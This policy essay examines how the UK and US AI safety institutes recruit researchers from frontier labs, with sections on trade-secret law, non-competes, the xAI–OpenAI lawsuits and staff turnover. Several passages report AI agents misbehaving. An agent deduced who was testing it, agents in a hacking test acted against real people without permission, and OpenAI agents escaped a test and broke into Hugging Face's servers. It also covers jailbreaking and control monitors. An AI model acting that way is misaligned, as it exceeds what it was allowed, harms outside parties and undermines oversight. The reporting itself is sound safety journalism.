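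AISI has also developed experts of its own. Xander Davies, who leads the red team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after studying at Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Few companies could give a graduate as much practice on their competitors' unreleased models. In spring 2026 Davies's team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. According to The Star, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

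The AI Security Institute learned some lessons from mistakes. In April 2026, according to its blog, staff put an AI agent in a sealed environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite their precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together some of the institute's recent research. The institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a more serious case. During a routine hacking test, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Staff had given them access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters to see everything the models could do.

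AISI has since tightened its security, though that work was still unfinished in October. Recruiting more people from the labs might not have prevented the incident, because the labs have had testing incidents too. Nobody seems to have had a reliable method that new hires could have brought to AISI.

### Geoffrey Irving's two years at AISI

Irving has written about the job twice, after six months and after two years. Before he accepted it, he asked what he would do, since other people were already testing models. He recalls in *Why I joined AISI* (2024) that somebody asked what he thought, so he went to a whiteboard and wrote a long list of topics. An older organisation would probably have had a post for him to fill. The analyst studies suggest that stars do worse when they join to start something new, but Irving's colleagues at least wanted him to decide what it should be.

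He began by spending roughly 80% of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, and 20% on general advice. By the end the proportions had reversed, with about 80% of his time spent with most of AISI's research teams and 20% on alignment (Irving, 2026, *Reflections on AISI*). The team he helped to start had split into several.

Inventors' colleagues seem to learn through this kind of close contact. But Irving describes only how he spent his time, not what anyone learned from him. A recruit whom every team consults may be spreading knowledge widely, or the teams may have become dependent on him.

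His account of research on AI control is more informative. Control means preventing a model from doing serious harm even if it tries to. When AISI took up the subject, no developer had such defences in place, so AISI couldn't have hired anyone with experience of running them at a lab. For the same reason, its researchers played games in which one side simulated the defences and the other attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun monitoring their models for this purpose, and by July 2026 AISI had a team testing the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

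Irving also found that government bureaucracy hindered AISI less over time. When staff got results with the freedom they had, officials gave them more.

In 2026 Irving announced that he was leaving AISI for family reasons. He planned to return to the San Francisco Bay Area, start a nonprofit for alignment research and continue advising AISI. By November AISI no longer listed him among its leaders, and one of its two research directors was Pawan Mudigonda, a former Google DeepMind researcher. AISI still recruits from the labs for some of its most senior jobs, even though it has 100 technical staff it could promote. It is too soon to tell whether the teams he advised will do as well without him.

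### What recruitment did not supply

The Star reports that AISI's researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained. This limits what they can learn from their tests. If a model answers difficult questions correctly, the researchers may not know whether it worked out the answers or saw them in training. They also may not know whether a model behaves well because its developer trained it on very similar tests.

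Recruits can fill only a little of this gap, because their knowledge soon goes out of date and someone from Google DeepMind may know almost nothing about OpenAI's methods.

Agreements with the companies help more. In late 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to share data with AISI and publish research with it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have promised to work with AISI as part of wider agreements with the UK government. AISI says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to the companies' approaches to development, which is hard to reconcile with the New York Times article. The companies may explain how they protect and monitor their models but not how they train them, or they may have become more open after the article appeared in May.

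Some companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like its own employees', and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. In November OpenAI described its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Embedded evaluators can learn a lab's current methods without the lab losing an employee, but only within limits the lab accepts, and none of these evaluators is a government body.

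Access to the models also depends on the companies' goodwill. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. But in 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still had no legal power to make companies share their models.

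In September 2026, the White House asked the frontier labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished reviewing them. AISI got its access back after 17 days. It had the same experts and software throughout, so the episode shows unusually clearly that expertise doesn't secure access. A longer interruption would also have left AISI's testers less practised, because they learn something from each new model.

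### Similar recruits at the American institute

The United States began with a recruit much like Irving. In 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety at its new institute, now CAISI. The department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, lists his qualifications: he had led alignment research at OpenAI, pioneered a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and launched the testing project that became METR. He had therefore already built an evaluation team.

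At the end of that year, the two institutes together tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

In April 2026 the Trump administration chose another researcher from the labs, Collin Burns, to direct CAISI. Burns had worked at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic. The administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* (2026). MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed him when it realised where he had worked. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said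 only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The new director, Chris Fall, was a scientist who had managed research for the Energy Department and came from the nonprofit MITRE. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he resigned in July after three months and that the head of CAISI's parent agency took over as acting director. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* had reported doubts about whether CAISI could still share its findings with the public.

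CAISI kept working throughout. It had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In July it joined AISI in assessing the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and AISI published the results.

### Why the two institutes diverged

Christiano and Irving had such similar experience that hiring can't explain much of the difference at the start, but it may explain more of what followed. Few companies train frontier models, so an administration that rules out former employees of one of them loses a large share of the candidates. People at the other labs might also hesitate to leave a well-paid job for a post that could end within a week.

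Money probably matters more. The Star reports that CAISI will receive about $10 million in 2026. AISI gets £66 million a year, or around $88 million, which is nearly nine times as much. The Star compares CAISI's $10 million with £360 million of government money for AISI, but this exaggerates the gap because the £360 million must cover more than five years. An institute with $10 million can employ a few excellent people, but it would struggle to pay for the engineers, computing and years of work behind Inspect and the other layers.

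The institutes' mandates differ less than they seem to. Both test models under agreements with companies, and CAISI, the American institute, is in some ways better placed to get access, since the White House asked the labs to put American agencies first. If access were the main reason for the gap between the institutes, CAISI should have got further.

Political backing seems the best explanation, partly because it determines most of the others. AISI has kept political support under three prime ministers and through a change of governing party. Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) records that on 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, read parts of a letter from AISI to a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI had told him current safety methods had "significant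 limitations". CAISI's staff, by contrast, have worked for an administration that renamed their institute, removed one director within days and put another in charge for three months.

AISI has changed directors too. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Ollie Ilott, and was then replaced by Henry de Zoete, a former adviser to the prime minister. But Hogarth and Leung have been there since 2023, and Ilott is still in government, leading a new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Leung became both its security adviser and AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

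Good hiring may also be part of the reason an institute gets backing. If Irving is right that results earned AISI more freedom, its early recruits helped create the conditions that later ones enjoyed. A comparison of two countries can't separate the effect of hiring from the effect of backing, but it does suggest that a government can recruit the right person and still get little from it.

### Conflicts of interest

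There was an argument for removing Burns, whatever the administration's motives. CAISI tests unreleased models from companies that compete with each other. A director who has just left one of them might favour it without meaning to, and the others might share less if they suspected this. Such a director might also still have friends at the former employer, or hope to return.

The UK dealt with a clear financial conflict without losing Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, who sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and by May 2026 was heading for $900 billion. At that price, a stake worth £10,000 when he took the job would have grown to over £2 million, ignoring the effect of new shares. Requiring people to sell their stakes protects the institute's independence, but it is hardest on those from the most successful companies, who may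 have most of their savings in their employer's shares.

Government testers who sell their shares in a lab still have a reason not to offend it if they might one day want a post there. Christiano had tested OpenAI's models for the US government before he joined the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation. He had left OpenAI years before he worked for the government, and his joining the committee may well be good for OpenAI's safety.

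### Do recruits bring the labs' assumptions?

A recruit with no financial interest in a lab can still think the way people there do. The best evidence is Irving's account of his own thinking. When he left DeepMind, he believed he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he thought most of the research worth doing needed a frontier lab's models and computing power. He now calls this "a bad take" and says he had his "AI lab blinders on".

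Irving accepts that some research is easier inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the newest models. People who do that research can easily come to see it as the research that matters. Irving adds that shared preferences and some groupthink keep the companies' safety teams within a fairly narrow range of strategies. An institute that recruited mostly from those teams might check carefully whether the companies were carrying out their strategies well but never ask whether they had chosen the right ones.

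He wrote this when he was about to found an independent research group, so he had reason to favour independent research. But he is criticising his own earlier judgement, which people seldom do just to make a point. He changed his mind while working at AISI, which suggests that people can lose the assumptions they bring from a lab once they work elsewhere.

People who leave a lab for the government are also unlikely to have been the lab's most devoted employees. Irving had felt uneasy at DeepMind because safety research there also sped up AI progress. AISI's other staff come from universities, the intelligence agencies and elsewhere, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, is an Oxford neuroscientist. In February 2026, AISI announced funding for 60 outside projects on alignment, which should bring in ideas that neither the labs nor their former employees would have had.

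AISI's dependence on the companies for access to their models could make it as cautious as shared assumptions would. An institute that can lose its access at any time has reason to choose questions the companies will help with, even if none of its staff ever worked for one. A legal right to test models would remove much of that pressure. If AISI's research then moved further from the companies' own, the earlier overlap probably came more from the need for access than from where its staff had trained.

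## What may recruits share, how long do they stay, and who loses by the move?

Recruits often know things they aren't allowed to tell their new employer. American and British courts let people take their general skills to any job, but not their old employer's trade secrets. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main American federal law on the subject, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it.

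In a leading British case, a sales manager left a company that sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans, then set up a competitor with several of his colleagues. They knew the company's customers, delivery routes and prices. In 1986 the Court of Appeal let them use this knowledge, because a former employee's duty of confidence covers only trade secrets and information of similar importance.

### What a safety researcher may reuse

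A researcher might spend three years at one lab testing whether models could help with hacking, then join another. The researcher has learned that multiple-choice questions reveal little about what a model can do with software tools, that a broken tool can make a capable model look weak, and that somebody needs to check the automated marking. Most experienced testers know these things, so they are general skill, and the researcher may use them from the first day.

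The old lab's 500 unpublished test questions are probably a trade secret. The lab limits who can see them, and they lose much of their value if they leak, because a developer could train a model on the answers. The researcher is not allowed to take the file, and retyping the questions from memory would usually be no better legally. Writing 500 new questions on the same subject is fine.

Much of what a new safety team would like to know lies between these examples. The researcher may remember that a certain filter failed against a certain attack, and that the old lab needed four months to find out why. The lesson that such filters are fragile is close to general skill, but the details of the attack and the repair could save a competitor those four months, so they may be trade secrets. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, whose official commentary explicitly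 states that trade secrets can include the results of costly research showing that a process does not work. Recruits most need legal advice about sharing their knowledge of what failed, which is part of what makes them useful.

### Non-competes and paid notice

An employer can rarely find out what a former employee tells a competitor, so many employers try to delay the move with a non-compete clause, which bars someone from working for a competitor for a set period. California has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses since 1872, and since 2024 its law has also covered clauses that employees signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so a researcher can leave one of them and start at another within days.

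British courts enforce a non-compete if it is no broader or longer than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. British employers also use garden leave, in which departing employees are paid during their notice period but stay away from work and can't start another job. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff and paid them during that time. After a year away, a researcher's knowledge of how to test models is a year out of date. AISI doesn't compete with the labs, so non-competes may not stop people from joining it, which would give it an advantage over companies recruiting in London.

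States that enforce non-competes differ from California in many other ways, so a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of the clauses. For a better test, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, studied a 1985 Michigan antitrust law that repealed the state's ban on non-competes, apparently by accident. They used difference-in-differences to compare Michigan's inventors with those in states that still didn't enforce the clauses, and allowed for Michigan's dependence on the car industry.

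Inventors in Michigan became less likely to change employer after the state began enforcing non-competes. The effect was stronger for inventors with firm-specific skills and those who specialised in a narrow technical field, probably because a specialist's alternatives are mostly competitors. Safety researchers at frontier labs are also specialists with few possible employers, so non-competes probably restrict them more than they restrict most engineers. This doesn't show that Michigan was worse off overall, because employers may train people more willingly if they expect to keep them.

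### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

Californian companies can't rely on non-competes, so to protect their secrets they have to sue over the secrets themselves. In 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching engineers and encouraging them to bring confidential information. In Taiwan, courts barred Liang Mong-song from working for Samsung even after his non-compete had expired.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left to join OpenAI at around the same time. The ruling was in line with earlier cases. A commentary on Mondaq explains that federal courts in the western states do not infer that a company used a secret just because it hired someone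 into a similar job.

xAI's second attempt concentrated on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had worked on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. During recruitment, OpenAI had asked him to give a presentation on a past project. According to xAI, his slides described which training methods had worked best and what problems xAI had found, and the first page bore the words "confidential material".

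Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without another chance to amend it. Her reasons are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*:

- Asking candidates about their work is a routine part of hiring. If that counted as encouraging theft, employers would risk a lawsuit whenever they asked.
- xAI had not shown that OpenAI's interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing trade secrets. It was unclear how much detail Li gave or whether he even displayed the slides. The interviewers could have taken "confidential" to refer to his own agreement with OpenAI.
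- Even if they had known, xAI alleged only that OpenAI had passively received the secrets. Misappropriation requires a company to acquire them actively, disclose them or use them.

The ruling protects the new employer more than the recruit. Lin did not find that Li had kept xAI's secrets confidential, and xAI has sued him separately. She ruled on xAI's allegations before any trial of the evidence, so the case doesn't show how much OpenAI learned from its recruits.

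On 13 July xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and within hours OpenAI asked the judge to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). OpenAI argues that xAI sued to discourage its staff from joining a competitor (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit*). Even a failed lawsuit can discourage them, since few engineers want to spend a year answering lawyers' questions.

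Apple has so far done better with a similar complaint. It sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI had used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. In August Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) reports that in October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, and OpenAI offered not to use the disputed information while the case continued. OpenAI has accused a former employee of taking OpenAI's files to Apple.

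None of these accusations has gone to trial. But an interviewer who asks about a secret project by its codename is looking for secret information, whereas xAI could show only that OpenAI had asked about past work. A new safety team can avoid seeking such information by asking candidates how they would test a model rather than what their current employer's tests found.

### When safety knowledge is confidential

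Labs publish a lot of safety research, and they may have more reason to share it than their training methods, since an accident at one lab could harm them all. But safety staff also see unreleased models, weaknesses that an attacker could exploit and details of the company's computer systems. In 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they gave few details, which is also what one would expect if the agreements were preventing them from speaking.

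In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager.

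OpenAI said an investigation had found that the safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It hasn't published the specific violations.

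The three dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and the researchers say in their joint letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, they also deny leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

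Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to METR can still tell it more than the company has authorised. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. An investigator might need such information to explain how agents got out of a test, but it would also help anyone who wanted to break in.

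Safety researchers have little legal protection here. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who says that California generally protects whistleblowers only if they report to the government, law enforcement or their own company. Bullock knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one.

A safety researcher who leaves a lab for an outside evaluator may therefore know about a danger at the lab but have no safe way to tell new colleagues. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, and in November announced it as one of its embedded evaluators. Such evaluators may see some of what a recruit would have to keep secret.

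### Recruits who leave soon after arriving

Even knowledge that recruits are allowed to share is of limited use to an employer if they leave before sharing it. In July 2026 Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had founded with Mira Murati and others from OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that she was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Luke Metz, another of the four, returned to OpenAI and then moved to Meta. Several researchers Meta recruited for its superintelligence unit also left quickly, some for OpenAI.

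These people are well known, and journalists don't write about the researchers who stay, so such reports can't show how long a typical recruit remains. Very high pay isn't always enough to keep them, according to the same reports. Axios reports that top researchers also care about computing power, influence over what their employer builds and the freedom to pursue their own approach. Weng said that being a co-founder had affected her health and that she wanted a more focused job.

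A short stay gives an employer disproportionately little productive work, because a recruit must first learn the new lab's systems. If that takes six months, a recruit who leaves after a year has done six months of fully productive work. One who stays three years has done 30 months, or five times as much for three times the stay. The shorter stay also leaves little time to teach anyone.

How much an organisation keeps when a recruit leaves depends on what the recruit did there. Singh and Agrawal's figures suggest that recruits personally account for nearly half of the extra use of their ideas in the first two years, and most of that presumably stops when they go. Tools, written procedures and test results stay, as do any people the recruit hired or trained. John Schulman spent about six months at Anthropic before he joined Thinking Machines, but Anthropic already had a team in his field that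 could continue the research he had worked on. At a new organisation with two safety researchers, losing one could end the project.

An employer that expects recruits to stay only a short time can pair each one with a colleague from the start, and ask for a working tool or a documented method early instead of an ambitious result in the third year. Government institutes have particular reason to do this, because some of their staff see the job as temporary.

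### Does poaching add expertise or only move it?

Hiring a safety researcher from another lab moves expertise without immediately adding to the world's total. Whether the total later grows depends on what the researcher does in the new job and what happens to the old team.

The studies disagree about how much source firms lose. Parrotta and Pozzoli found no sign that Danish firms suffered when productive workers left, but this finding rests on a doubtful assumption. The studies of early deaths found clear losses, both for an inventor's closest collaborators and for firms that had relied on one worker's knowledge of a product. Most of the Danish recruits were ordinary skilled workers whom a firm could replace. A senior safety researcher at a frontier lab is probably more like the inventors.

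OpenAI shows how few people a safety function can depend on. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that most of the company's leaders with a safety role had left or moved to other work. One of them, Aleksander Mądry, had led the team that prepared for catastrophic risks. A former senior employee said that Mądry had at one point been the only person with a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". But OpenAI itself reassigned him. A lab can weaken its own safety team even if competitors hire no one from it, and when researchers leave after that, their departure may be more a result of the team's weakness than a cause of it.

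Source firms also get some knowledge back. In *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, by Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), chip firms became more likely to cite the companies that had hired their employees. *Gone but Not Forgotten*, by Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006), estimated that when inventors moved to another city, about 50% more knowledge flowed from them back to their old city than if they had never lived there. The inventors had kept their friendships, and former colleagues still heard about their work.

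The 50% figure is for cities, so some of the benefit may have gone to people at other firms, and it doesn't show how much an old employer recovers. Both studies also rely on patents, which anyone may read and cite. A safety researcher can discuss a published paper with former colleagues, but not unpublished test results. Knowledge is therefore likely to flow back to the old employer most when the new employer publishes the research. That knowledge also can't replace having someone available every day when a test goes wrong.

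A toy calculation shows how the sizes of the two teams matter. Suppose, as in the earlier formula for know-how, that each team's output depends on the square root of its size. One team has ten people and the other has two, and one person moves:

| Move | Combined output before | Combined output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the team of ten to the team of two | 4.58 | 4.73 | +3% |
| The same, but the recruit is half as productive after the move | 4.58 | 4.58 | almost none |
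| From the team of two to the team of ten | 4.58 | 4.32 | −6% |

Moving from a large team to a small one helps, but the gain disappears if the recruit loses half their productivity by leaving colleagues and tools behind. Moving from a small team to a large one does harm even if the recruit loses no productivity. Large, well-equipped labs attract researchers, so the harmful move may well be more common.

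Adding the two outputs also assumes that one lab's strength can make up for another's weakness. This is roughly true of research that both labs publish, but not of safeguards, because a good filter at Anthropic doesn't stop anyone from misusing Grok. If a company keeps releasing frontier models after its safety staff leave, as xAI did, the staff's work elsewhere may not offset the added risk.

Several kinds of move look like a net gain for safety. Jan Leike said that his team at OpenAI had sometimes struggled to get computing power, so when he moved to Anthropic, OpenAI lost less of his potential work than Anthropic gained. Someone who leaves a lab to publish can make knowledge available to everyone. Obsolete reports that Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on preparing for advanced AI, gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving. A researcher who joins AISI can help test models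 from every leading lab instead of one. Competition for staff may also raise pay and draw new people into safety research, but that takes years and none of these studies measured it.

The move is more likely to do harm if the researcher was the only person who understood an important system, leaves just before a release, or stops working on safety. The last may apply to Weng, who led safety research at OpenAI before leaving to found Thinking Machines. She was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve later generations of AI.

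The old employer can reduce the damage if the researcher has time to train a successor. Garden leave keeps departing researchers away from new secrets, but it also makes it harder for them to train the colleagues who will take over their work.
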